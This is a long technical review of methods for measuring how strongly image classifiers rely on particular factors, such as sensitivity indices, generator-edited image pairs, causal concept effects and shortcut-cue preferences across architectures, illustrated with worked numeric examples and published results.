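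For b in the two-valued example, the elementary effects are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, a clear sign that the effects are cancelling. For a, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. Campolongo and colleagues warn that the mean alone can miss an important factor in this way. They propose averaging the absolute values, which gives 3 for a and 1 for b. A factor with a large mean absolute effect and a small ordinary mean has effects of both signs. Like the mean absolute effect, the median absolute logit change that Sixt and colleagues reported does not depend on the signs of the effects.

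*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) explicitly connects one-at-a-time experiments with the total effect. Its design starts at a random point, takes one step for each factor, and repeats this from new random points. This produces the differences needed to calculate the total effect. A collection of image pairs with randomly drawn starting images has the same structure. Critics of one-at-a-time designs and advocates of image pairs therefore agree more than their vocabulary suggests, provided that the starting images vary.

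Random starts do not reveal which factors interact with each other. The total effect of b exceeds its first-order effect, which shows that b interacts with some other factor, but not that the other factor is c. Redrawing two factors together can identify the pair. For b and c, this gives a joint total effect of 0.1, while their separate total effects sum to 0.2. The difference of 0.1 is the part of the variance that involves both. Testing every pair among ten factors would require 45 joint tests.

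Effects that require a rare combination of factor values are harder to find. Suppose a network's logit falls by 10 only when each of three factors is in the top tenth of its range. A pair that changes one of these factors shows the effect only if two conditions are met. The other two factors must already be in their top tenths, which is true of 1 starting image in 100, and the redraw must move the changed factor into or out of its top tenth, which happens 18% of the time. With 5,000 pairs, about nine would show the effect. The median absolute change would not reveal it, and the mean squared change would depend on only a few pairs.

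### When one cue can replace another

Suppose a network outputs a logit of +2 for pictures that contain horns, grass or both, and −2 for all others. If a picture shows a horned cow on grass, removing only the horns or only the grass leaves the logit at +2, because the other cue remains. Testing each cue separately on this picture therefore shows no effect of either, although removing both lowers the logit to −2.

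Starting from a picture with neither cue suggests the opposite, because adding either one switches the prediction. The result therefore depends on the starting pictures. If horns and grass each appear independently in half of the pictures, then half of the starting pictures lack grass, and the horns decide the prediction in those. Each cue has a first-order effect of 1/3 and a total effect of 2/3, and resampling whether it appears flips the prediction in 25% of pairs.

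If each cue instead appears in 90% of the pictures, grass is missing from only 10% of them, and a redraw adds or removes horns in only 18% of pairs. The flip rate for horns therefore falls to 1.8%, even though the network's rule hasn't changed. A low flip rate can mean either that the network ignores a cue or that a substitute cue is almost always present.

This kind of redundancy is plausible in a trained network, because two cues that usually occur together give it two ways to reach the correct label. The direct check is to remove the suspected substitutes together. Sobol′ defined the indices for groups of factors as well as single ones, so the same calculation works when several factors are redrawn together. But someone has to suspect the right group, and ten factors form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible trios.

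### Combinations missing from the training data

The derivation above assumed independent factors. Training sets with shortcuts violate this assumption by design.

In the data with red circles and blue squares, redrawing the colour independently of the shape produces blue circles and red squares, which are missing from training. Redrawing the colour only from those that occur with the given shape avoids such images, but then circles stay red and squares stay blue, so the image never changes. Every factor therefore has a total effect of zero, even for the network with the logit 4c, which uses only colour.

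First-order effects fail in the opposite direction. A network with logit 4c ignores shape, but its average logit over the training images is +4 for circles and −4 for squares, so shape has a first-order effect of 1. Jansen showed that a first-order effect cannot exceed the total effect when the inputs are independent. Here the first-order effect is 1 and the total effect is 0, and both numbers reflect the correlation between colour and shape in the data more than they reflect the network.

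Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input of a model as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and estimate its average effect on the output from recorded cases. Each case shows the outcome under only one treatment, so the estimate requires positivity, the assumption that every treatment has some chance of occurring whatever the case's other characteristics. The red-circle data break this assumption. With a generator, the experimenter can still compute the effect by producing the blue circle and running it through the network.

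The result is still open to interpretation. Training never constrained the network's response to blue circles, so that response could depend on the image's unfamiliarity as well as its colour. But networks 4c and 4s can only be distinguished using unfamiliar combinations, so the sensible compromise is to report how unusual the altered images are and check whether the effect also appears in familiar ones.

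Two4Two lets an experimenter check whether the effect of changing an animal's shape comes from the unfamiliarity of the resulting images. A clear Peeky with round blocks is unusual, but all shapes are equally common between leg positions of 0.45 and 0.55, so the experimenter can redraw the shape there without leaving the training distribution. If leg positions are spread evenly within each class, this band contains about 13% of the images. If the effect of shape were as large there as elsewhere, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for it. A smaller effect could mean either that unfamiliarity contributes to the effect elsewhere or that the network relies on shape only when the legs are far from the boundary.

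Where one factor causes another, as age causes grey hair, there is the additional problem of deciding what to hold fixed.

### How far to move a factor

Reliance also depends on the range of the changes. For the logit 2x + y, if x and y both vary evenly between −1 and +1, the total effects are 0.8 for x and 0.2 for y. If y varies between −4 and +4 instead, the total effects are 0.2 for x and 0.8 for y, so the ranking reverses even though the network is the same.

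Dividing each change by the size of the step, as Morris did, removes the dependence on range for a linear effect, but it makes the result depend on the unit. An effect per radian is 57 times as large as the same effect per degree. In *morris*, the documentation of a widely available program for the method, Pujol strongly recommends rescaling the factors first, because otherwise users may misinterpret factors of different orders of magnitude. Rescaling each factor to its full range makes the result depend on the chosen range again.

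The best way to choose the new values depends on the purpose. Drawing them from their distribution in the training data shows how much each factor contributes to the variation of the logit over images with typical values. Drawing them from the renderer's full range tests how the network responds to more extreme images. Changing each factor by a step that people find equally noticeable would suit a comparison between the network and human vision. Anyone who publishes a ranking should also state the distribution they used.

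A factor's total effect also depends on the other factors' ranges, because it is a share of V. If every image in the example had a = +1, the variance of 3a + bc would drop from 10 to 1, and the total effects of b and c would rise from 0.1 to 1. The half mean squared change for b would still be 1. Reporting this unscaled number with the index lets readers tell whether a factor has become more influential or the others have become less variable.

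The scaled index has an advantage for comparing networks because it does not depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles the median absolute change and quadruples the mean squared change, even though every predicted class stays the same. The total effect, the flip rate and R² do not change.

### Choosing a measure

Each measure suits a different question. The last two columns show the values for 3a + bc, with a and b as two-valued factors.

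| Question | Measure | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the predicted class change? | Prediction flip rate | 50% | 0% |
| How large is a typical logit change? | Median absolute logit change, always switching the value | 6 | 2 |
| Does raising the factor move the logit steadily in one direction? | R² of changes | 1 | 0 |
| How much does the factor contribute by itself? | First-order effect | 0.9 | 0 |
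| How much does it contribute alone and through interactions? | Total effect | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Puy and colleagues recommend first-order effects for ranking factors and total effects for deciding which can be left out. Of the measures in the table, the total effect most closely matches reliance, but it treats all logit changes of the same size alike. A rise from −2 to +2 takes the probability of class A from 12% to 88%, and a rise from +8 to +12 takes it from 99.97% to 99.999%, yet both add 16 to the sum of squares. For someone concerned with decisions, only the first change matters much, so the flip rate or the same calculation with probabilities would be a better measure.

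Puy and colleagues caution that variance can also be a poor summary of a distribution that is skewed or has several peaks. The logits of a good two-class network are likely to have two peaks, one for each class, so it is worth plotting the individual changes before relying on their mean square.

Sixt and colleagues reported medians, which can't be used to calculate a mean square, so the total effects of the ten Two4Two factors remain unknown. The image pairs they had already generated would have been enough to estimate these effects if the redraws were independent. They released the trained network and their code, and computing the effects now would show how much of the influence of bending, pitch and yaw the near-zero R² values miss.

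## Applying the test to realistic images

The Two4Two experiment used only images of animals made of blocks. Most classifiers in use learned from photographs, so measuring their reliance on a factor requires image pairs that look like photographs. With generators that produce such images, it is usually harder to be sure that only one factor changed.

### Exact control or realism

A photorealistic renderer works the same way as Two4Two. It stores a scene as three-dimensional objects, surface materials, lights and a camera, and calculates the picture from them. If the experimenter turns a chair by 30 degrees, its shadow moves too, but every other setting stays the same. Someone has to model each object and write each setting, which is laborious. Chen, Weissl and Stocco note in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) that tests based on such hand-built models may not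 carry over to other kinds of images.

Rendered scenes also tend to look different from photographs, for example because their surfaces are too clean. Whether this distorts the measurement depends on how the rendered look affects the logit. Suppose a network's logit is 2z + r, where z is the factor and r is the strength of the rendered look. Both images of a pair have the same r, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the measured effect of 2 per unit of z also holds for photographs. If the logit is instead 2z(1 − r), with r = 0 for photographs and r = 0.5 for renders, the rendered pairs give an effect of 1 per unit of z, although photographs would give 2. An experimenter who has only renders cannot tell which case applies.

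A learned generator can produce realistic faces or street scenes without anyone modelling them by hand, because it is trained on photographs. But nobody defined its settings, so the claim that only one factor changed needs evidence, whereas with a renderer that claim is true by construction.

### How a learned generator edits an attribute

StyleGAN is a family of image generators for subjects such as faces, dogs and cars. The network converts a list of random numbers into an intermediate list, then uses that list to calculate the style channels, which are numbers that adjust the layers that draw the image. The version Chen and colleagues used has 9,088 channels. Those in early layers mostly affect pose and shape, and those in later layers mostly affect texture and lighting. To make an image pair, the experimenter generates a face, adds a fixed amount to one channel, and generates the face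 again with all other channels unchanged.

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a caption. An experimenter can change a word in the caption and generate a new image, or use an editing program that applies a phrase such as "grey hair" to an existing photograph. StarGAN, another learned generator, takes a photograph and a list of attributes and alters the photograph to match.

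These networks learned attributes such as beards and glasses from photographs, in which some attributes often occur together. If most people with glasses in the training photographs also had grey hair, an edit that adds glasses may also turn some hair grey. Researchers call a set of settings disentangled if each one controls a single attribute. Chen and colleagues cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for StyleGAN's style channels and 0.54 for its intermediate list, and acknowledge that the separation is imperfect.

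An edit that only occasionally changes a second feature can still produce a false result. Suppose a network's logit for "old" is +2 if the hair is grey and −2 if it is not, regardless of glasses. An editor adds glasses to people without grey hair, and in 20% of cases it also turns their hair grey. The prediction flips in 20% of pairs, and the average logit change is 0.8. The experimenter would attribute both to glasses, and testing more pairs would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. Sorting the pairs by whether the hair changed would reveal the mistake, but only if the experimenter thought to check the hair.

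### Searching for influential edits

Chen and colleagues built Detect, a tool that searches StyleGAN's channels for changes that affect a given classifier. For each generated face, it uses the gradient to estimate how sensitive the logit is to each channel, and keeps those with the highest estimated sensitivity. This took about 5 seconds, whereas trying a small change in every channel took 140 seconds. Detect then moves each selected channel by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and records the edit as influential if confidence drops by more than 40%. Finally, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, compares the original and edited images to judge whether the edit changed the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect.

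The test was applied to two networks that detect eyeglasses. One was a ResNet-50 with all its weights trained for the task, which reached 99.70% test accuracy. The other was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It kept its weights from earlier training except in its final layers, which were new, and it reached 99.17%. Of the ResNet's 415 influential edits, 329 (79%) changed the glasses, compared with 55 of 168 (33%) for the transformer. The edits unrelated to the presence of glasses that most affected the ResNet included changes to frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. Those that most affected the transformer included changes to face width and lighting. The two networks therefore responded to quite different changes, even though their test accuracy was almost the same.

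The size of the difference is less certain, because these counts include only channels that mattered for more than one face. That rule kept 415 of the ResNet's 548 influential edits but only 168 of the transformer's 524, so the comparison leaves out about two thirds of the transformer's influential edits. The networks differed in both architecture and training, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

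Detect also provides narrower evidence than a random sample of image pairs would. Chen and colleagues call an irrelevant feature spurious if at least one pair exists in which changing it shifts the logit by more than a threshold. By that standard, the bend of the spine would probably be spurious in the Two4Two network, even though its effect had no consistent direction. This search is useful for finding failures, but the number of failures it finds does not show how strongly the network relies on a feature on average.

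Diffusion models make it possible to search a wider range of attributes. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, point out that earlier explanation methods based on generators like StyleGAN usually handle only single subjects, such as faces or leaves, and need a person to name each attribute they discover. Their own method, DiffEx, starts with a vision-language model that compiles a list of attributes arranged in levels, such as "beard" with "goatee" below it. A diffusion-based editor then applies an attribute s to each of N photographs, and the method averages the classifier's score C over the edited versions:

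f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s)).

Here xᵢ is a photograph and g is the editor. The search starts with the broad attributes, keeps those with the highest scores, and then tests their subtypes.

The formula does not subtract the score of the unedited photographs, but this does not affect the ranking if the same photographs are used for every attribute, because the subtracted amount would be the same each time. DiffEx therefore ranks attributes by their average signed change. An attribute that raises the score for half the people and lowers it equally for the others would have an average change of zero, like the factor b in the logit 3a + bc.

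Searching a long list of attributes also favours edits with side effects. If the editor also changes the apparent age whenever it adds a certain kind of beard, that beard may rank near the top for an age classifier. The highest-ranked attributes therefore most need checking for side effects.

### Shuffling concepts across captions

In *DEPICT*, Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) edit captions to rank a fixed set of concepts by how much a classifier depends on them. Their captions for everyday scenes are simple lists, such as "2 person, 1 couch". To test the importance of couches, they shuffle the couch entries among the captions, leave the other entries in place, and generate new images with a diffusion model. They compare the classifier's performance on these images with its performance on images generated from the unshuffled captions. A large drop means the classifier relied on couches.

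They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image of the class a higher score than a randomly chosen image outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

This differs from comparing image pairs in two ways. The captions do not specify layout or lighting, so these can differ between the two sets of images. The size of the drop also depends on how common the concept is, because shuffling changes few captions if almost all or almost none of them mention a couch.

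Jabbour and colleagues tested whether the method recovers true reliance by building classifiers whose workings they knew. Each classifier estimates which concepts are present, then adds up these estimates with known weights. The correct importance of a concept is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its estimate, which accounts for how often the concept occurs.

| Classifiers | Correlation with the correct importance | 95% interval |
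|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| 15 classifiers of homes and hotels, each trained to depend on one concept | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.83 |
| 6 scene classifiers trained on ordinary data | 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.66 |

The agreement gets worse as the task gets closer to ordinary use. There are only six coloured shapes, and they are easy to generate. In the home and hotel data, a single concept matched the label perfectly, so the classifiers had one dominant feature to find. The last row is the most relevant to testing an existing classifier, but its interval includes zero, and six classifiers are too few to tell whether the method works there.

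Jabbour and colleagues also tested three classifiers of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They chose the training data so that one would depend on the patient's body mass index, one on age and one on sex. Shuffling the relevant caption entry lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.70 for body mass index, from 0.85 to 0.59 for age, and from 1.00 to 0.53 for sex. These drops are in the direction the training data would suggest, but changing the entries also changed how well a separate network could detect some findings in the images, such as lung opacity and lung lesions. Part of the drop might therefore come from changes to the lungs, so the authors advise caution. The rest of the caption was the radiologist's report, so the caption also contradicts itself after the shuffle if the report mentions the patient's age.

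### Replacing the background behind an object

Keeping the object's pixels and replacing everything around them avoids some of these problems, because the object cannot change by accident. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) used such images in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* to study classifiers made from text-to-image diffusion models. This kind of classifier adds noise to a photograph and has the diffusion model predict the noise under each candidate caption, for example one naming a dog and one naming a cat. It then chooses the class whose caption gives the smallest prediction error. For comparison, the researchers tested OpenCLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. OpenCLIP and the diffusion classifiers use the same component to process the captions.

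The images came from 20 classes of ImageNet-B, a collection of photographs with altered backgrounds.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
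| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

Conflicting colours lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by 5.5. Conflicting textures lowered them by 19.1 and 7.4 points. In both cases, the diffusion classifier lost more than twice as much as OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues write that OpenCLIP lost only about 2 points, which does not match their results. Backgrounds generated from the class name raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points, which suggests that its accuracy rises with a fitting background as well as falling with an unfitting one.

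The original photographs may not be the best baseline, though, because some of the loss may come from simply having a generated background. Regenerating the background from an automatic caption, without any intended conflict, lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 6.5 points and OpenCLIP's by 3.0. Compared with these regenerated images, conflicting colours lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 8.2 points and OpenCLIP's by 2.5, while conflicting textures lowered them by 12.6 and 4.4. The diffusion classifier is still the more sensitive model.

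The conclusion is less clear if we divide the error rate after the change by the error rate before, as in the main definition of model reliance. With conflicting textures, the diffusion classifier's error rate rises from 8.57% to 27.62%, a factor of 3.2, and OpenCLIP's rises from 2.48% to 9.90%, a factor of 4.0. By this measure OpenCLIP looks slightly more dependent on the background. But the accuracies for images with a background are consistent with a test set of 525 images, which would mean OpenCLIP made only 13 mistakes on the originals. A ratio with so few mistakes in the denominator is very uncertain, so the difference in percentage points is the better guide here.

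Fathi and colleagues attribute the result to the diffusion classifier's score, which adds up the prediction error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. For images with a background, they found that the background accounted for more of the error than the object did at every noise level.

Fathi and colleagues also used generated images to test combinations that are rare in photographs. They gave a network an image of a strawberry and a banana, and it had to choose a caption with the right colour for one of them, such as "a red strawberry and another object". With naturally coloured fruit, OpenCLIP chose the other fruit's colour 87% of the time and the right colour 11% of the time. With images from the generator DALL-E 3 that showed fruit in unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, it chose the other fruit's colour 36% of the time and the right colour 62%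 of the time. The diffusion classifier's results changed in the same direction. They conclude that the errors come from learned associations between fruits and colours. This is plausible, but the two sets of images came from different sources and may differ in more than colour. A stricter test would recolour the fruit in the same pictures.

### Age with and without grey hair

No factor in Two4Two causes another. In photographs of people, age affects hair colour, so an experimenter who makes a face look older has to decide whether to change the hair colour too.

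The direct effect of age is the change in the logit when hair colour is held fixed and only the other signs of age change. The total causal effect is the change when the hair is also allowed to turn grey as often as ageing would cause it to. This differs from the total-effect index of sensitivity analysis, which combines a factor's own contribution with its interactions and assumes that the factors do not influence each other.

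Suppose a classifier's logit for "old" is a + 3h − 2, where a is 1 for an aged face and 0 for a young one, and h is 1 for grey hair and 0 otherwise. Suppose ageing raises the probability of grey hair from 10% to 60%. The direct effect of age on the logit is 1, and the total causal effect is 1 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.5. A classifier with the logit 3h − 2, which depends only on hair, has a direct effect of 0 and a total causal effect of 1.5.

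Reliance is the direct effect, because it holds the other factors fixed. It correctly shows that the second classifier does not use the face. The total causal effect is more useful for predicting how the classifier's output would change as its users grow older.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a way to calculate effects of the second kind in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. Their framework combines the classifier, a generator that turns attributes into an image, and a causal model of how the attributes influence each other. Setting "young" to false in the causal model, for example, makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The method generates an image for each possible outcome, runs the classifier on each image, and weights the classifications by the probability of each outcome. If ageing would turn a certain man's hair grey with probability 0.6,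 and the classifier classifies his aged face as old only when the hair is grey, then ageing changes the classification with probability 0.6, which they call the probability of sufficiency.

The demonstration on realistic images used CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier and StarGAN as the generator. In one example, the classifier labelled two people as young. Adding glasses did not change either label, but adding grey hair made it classify the man as old.

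The framework also lets the experimenter set several attributes at once. The experimenter can measure the direct effect of age by setting "young" to false and keeping every attribute that age influences at its original value. The resulting image might show an old face with dark hair, a combination that could be unfamiliar to the classifier.

Measuring the direct effect requires a generator that can age a face without changing the hair, while measuring the total causal effect requires a correct causal model. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic procedure can verify such a model. They used a large language model to choose the direction of each causal link and added some constraints themselves, including that age and gender are independent. That constraint is sensible because any link between age and gender in a collection of celebrity photographs probably reflects who gets photographed.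 A generator that learned this link might make faces look more masculine as it ages them, and that change should not count toward either effect.

The same distinction applies to the chest X-rays. If ageing makes lungs more opaque, a test of age's total causal effect should let opacity change with age, while a test of its direct effect should hold opacity fixed. When opacity does change, it should change as much as ageing would change it, which may differ from what the correlation in one hospital's records suggests.

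### Checking that an edit changed only its target

No single check is enough, because each can miss a different kind of error.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate images without an edit and compare the classifier's performance with that on the originals | The generator itself affects the predictions | Errors that only edits introduce |
| Test whether the target attribute changed | The edit had no effect, or too little | Changes in other attributes |
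| Test whether the other attributes stayed the same | Side effects on attributes in the list | Attributes that nobody listed |
| Measure how much of the image changed | Broad changes across the picture | Small changes that matter to the classifier |
| Run the whole procedure on a classifier with known reliance | Wrong results, whatever their cause | Problems that arise only with other classifiers |

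Jabbour and colleagues applied four of the five checks, leaving out the measurement of how much the image changed. Regenerating the images without shuffling changed AUROC by at most 0.12 for the coloured shapes and by less than 0.10 for the home and hotel classifiers. These tolerances are fairly wide, since a concept with a small influence might lower AUROC by less. Using generated images on both sides of the comparison helps, because any loss that affects both sets equally cancels out.

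Three of the six ordinary scene classifiers failed this first check, meaning they did not treat the regenerated images like photographs, but the test for side effects found no problem with any of the six. The X-ray experiment had the opposite result. Regeneration changed performance by no more than 0.04, but the edits affected findings in the lungs. Passing one check therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

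A separate network usually tests whether attributes changed, and that network can make mistakes. If it learned to recognise grey hair from photographs in which grey-haired people also had wrinkles, it might detect grey hair after an edit that added only wrinkles. People are less likely to make this error. Chen and colleagues collected answers to 1,069 questions from 69 participants and used them to check several vision-language models' judgments about what an edit had changed and how to label the result. They then chose a model that agreed well with the participants and was cheap to run.

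If an edit clearly changed the glasses and slightly changed the eyebrows, they counted it as a change to the glasses. This rule is practical for sorting edits into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it attributes any effect of the eyebrow change to the glasses.

Measuring how much the image changed can support such judgments. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, Detect's edits for the glasses classifier scored 0.73, while those of Mimicry, an older tool that changes many of StyleGAN's numbers together, scored 0.42. Even a small change can matter, because networks can learn to use traces of JPEG compression that are largely invisible to people. An editor might likewise leave marks that affect the classifier but that no human rater would notice. Passing both images of a pair through the same editor, but applying the edit to only one, gives them more of these marks in common.

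A generated picture of something also may not affect a network the same way a photograph of it does. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested this with an explanation method that represents a concept, such as stripes, by a direction in the network's internal activity, from the average for other images to the average for images of stripes. The method then scores how much this direction contributes to a class such as zebra. This score does not measure reliance as an image pair does, but comparing the scores from generated images and photographs shows whether the network processes the two alike.

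They compared real and generated images for 41 concepts, using three generators and four classifiers. The average cosine similarity between the real and generated directions was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator, where 1 would mean the same direction. The importance scores differed by about 0.04 on average. When they used an image editor to remove the concept from the photographs of the class, the score based on real concept images fell by only 0.031 on average. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 0.04 ignores the sign of each difference and the 0.031 does not. Even so, switching from real to generated concept images seems to change the score about as much as removing the concept does.

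The scores based on generated images fell by 0.013 to 0.016 after the removal, half as much or less. One likely reason is that the generated images were too similar to each other. The average similarity among images of the same concept was 0.74 for real images and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones, using a measure based on CLIP, a network that compares images and text. Better prompts or newer generators might narrow the gap.

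To check the removals, Astolfi and colleagues compared the fall in the importance score with the fall in the classifier's probability for the correct class. The rank correlation was 0.66, so larger falls in one tended to accompany larger falls in the other. This suggests that the edits removed something the classifiers used, but it does not show that they removed only the named concept. Some of the tested concepts, such as the roundness of a golf ball and the wood of a wooden spoon, are hard to remove without changing the object itself.

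### Pairing photographs without a generator

Some kinds of images have no suitable generator. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) built approximate pairs from existing images instead. For example, they ran equal numbers of handwritten twos and threes through a network to get an embedding of each image, a list of numbers that summarises it. An algorithm then matched each two with a different three to minimise the total distance between matched embeddings. This method relies on their stated assumption that images with similar embeddings are also similar in everything except the factor of interest.

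They used the pairs to study embeddings rather than predictions. In 46 networks, they tested whether the change from two to three moves the embedding in a consistent direction. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, the direction was always more consistent than for randomly chosen pairs. But the direction from one kind of image fitted another kind, such as raised fingers, in only 46.9% of cases, and in only 18.3% for the change from dry to wet. A network's response to a change in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to its response in another.

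One could also run such pairs through a classifier and subtract the logits to estimate reliance. But matching every image has a limitation. Because each image appears in exactly one pair, the average logit change is

(1/n) Σ (ℓ′ₖ − ℓₖ) = (average logit of the second group) − (average logit of the first group),

whichever images are paired together. The matching makes the individual pairs more alike, which helps with measures such as the median absolute change, but it has no influence on the average.

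Suppose a classifier's logit is d + 3b, where d is 1 for a dirty kitchen and 0 for a clean one, and b is 1 for a bright photograph and 0 for a dark one. In the collection, 80 of the 100 clean kitchens and 40 of the 100 dirty ones are bright. The true effect of dirt is +1, but the average change from clean to dirty over all 100 pairs is 1 + 3 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.2, so dirt appears to lower the logit. Comparing the two groups' average logits without any matching gives the same result.

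Keeping only pairs with the same brightness solves the problem in this example. There are enough photographs for 40 bright pairs and 20 dark ones, and the average change over these 60 pairs is 1, but this leaves out the other 40 kitchens in each group. With real photographs, the experimenter would also have to match the size of the room, the camera angle and anything else the classifier might use, and each requirement leaves fewer pairs.

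## Training different architectures on data with several usable cues

Sixt and colleagues measured only one network. To find out how much the architecture matters, researchers train several kinds of network on the same images and compare the cues each one relies on.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures on dSprites figures. Four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) each had three values, one per class, and in the training images all four always indicated the same class. In the test images the cues varied independently, and they scored each network once for each cue, treating the class that cue indicated as the correct answer. With three classes, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 33.3% for each of the others.

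The simplest architecture was a fully connected network with five hidden layers and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The second, ResNet20, was a 20-layer convolutional network with residual connections, which carry a signal past some layers and add it to their output. The third was a vision transformer that divided each image into 64 patches.

All three networks relied on colour, with accuracies near 100% when colour determined the correct answer. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on each of the other cues, while ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little across ten random initialisations. When colour no longer indicated the class, scale became the dominant cue, and the order of the remaining cues did not change.

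ResNet20 can't have departed far from colour. Scale and colour indicate the same class in a third of the test images, and in the rest an answer that matches scale is wrong for colour. Therefore

accuracy for scale ≤ 1/3 + (1 − accuracy for colour).

A network that scores 95% for colour can score at most 38.3% for scale.

A score of 33.3% also doesn't prove that a network is insensitive to a cue. The toy networks 4c and 3c + s get the same scores on this kind of test, although 3c + s uses shape. The transformer's logits might also vary with scale without changing the predicted class. Image pairs that differ only in scale would show whether they do.

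A difference in optimisers also weakens the comparison. Scimeca and colleagues trained the fully connected network and ResNet20 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but trained the transformer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. Any difference between the transformer and ResNet20 could therefore come from the architecture or the optimiser. This is less of a problem for the networks' shared preference for colour, which appeared under both optimisers. It does not affect the difference between ResNet20 and the fully connected network, since both used Adam.

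The researchers repeated the experiment with UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. All three architectures followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had in dSprites. The three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on photographs in which the cues agreed, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. This is much less of a worry with dSprites, because the program that drew its figures had only a few settings.

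### Starting from a network that ignores colour

ResNet20 came to rely on colour every time it started from ordinary random weights. Scimeca and colleagues then started it from weights that already followed another cue. For example, they trained a network to follow orientation by using images with every combination of cue values and orientation as the label, so colour didn't help predict the label. They then added a random vector to the weights and retrained the network for 50 passes through the images in which all cues agree. The longer the vector can be before the network switches to another cue, the larger the region of weights from which training leads to the original cue.

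Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large changes to their weights. Those that followed shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour as the changes got larger. By this measure, colour had the largest region, then shape, scale and orientation. ResNet20 used the cues in the same order, except that scale came before shape. This difference may not mean much, because a change of a given size disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights.

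So the initial weights can determine which cue a ResNet20 follows, even when the architecture and the data stay the same. But to follow the other cue instead of colour, the network has to start near a solution that uses it, and none of the ten random initialisations was close enough.

The researchers also joined a network that followed colour to one that followed orientation by a curved path through the space of possible weights, chosen to keep the training loss near zero throughout. Most networks on the path followed colour, and the switch to orientation came close to the orientation end. Because they all fit the training images almost perfectly, the training loss cannot be used to tell where on the path a network lies. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the red circle and the blue square. Scimeca and colleagues take the long colour segment as a sign that colour solutions are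 more abundant, but one curve is weak evidence for that because it passes through a tiny part of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

### Does complexity explain the preference or restate it?

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of the cues to their complexity. Their theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which cannot be computed in general. As a substitute, they trained ResNet20s of different widths to classify by one cue at a time and looked for the smallest network that misclassified fewer than 1% of its training images. That network had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation.

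ResNet20 used the cues in exactly this order. Four cues have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time.

Each of these networks had only one valid cue to learn, so the cues did not compete, and the result could have contradicted the preference. The explanation is therefore not strictly circular. But both rankings come from ResNets. If a convolutional network extracts colour easily, it will need few weights to classify by colour and will also tend to follow colour when it has a choice. Both the number of weights and the preference would then result from how easily the network extracts colour.

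When a cue's complexity is measured by the number of weights needed to learn it, the result depends on the architecture as well as the cue. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way. A fully connected network with random initial weights would learn shape as easily as before, because it treats all pixel positions alike. Shape would be much harder for a convolutional network to learn, because its small filters depend on neighbouring pixels, though colour would be as easy as before. Shape would therefore need more weights in the convolutional network but not in the fully connected one.

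Colour also comes first in the fully connected network and the transformer, as the ResNet measurements predict. Testing whether complexity explains more than colour's lead would require measuring complexity separately in each architecture, preferably with cues that the architectures rank differently.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, measured how difficult a cue is to learn by counting passes through the training data instead of weights. Their black-and-white images contained two cues to the class. One was a scatter of pixels that was even, concentrated in the centre or concentrated in the corners. The other was a combination of three small symbols. Each cue took up 27 pixels, so neither had an advantage in size. When only one cue was present, fully connected networks needed an average of 95 passes to learn the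 scatter and 849 to learn the symbols.

After training on images with both cues, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified 96.2% of images correctly from the scatter alone and 33.3% from the symbols alone, which is chance for three classes. The symbols were, if anything, the more reliable cue, since networks trained on them alone reached 100%, compared with 99.25% for the scatter. The main result was the same for networks with one to ten hidden layers and 10 to 500 units per layer, but it changed with the training data. When 23% of the training images had a scatter from the wrong class, a network of the same size learned both cues and scored 85.0% from the symbols alone and 77.4% from the scatter alone.

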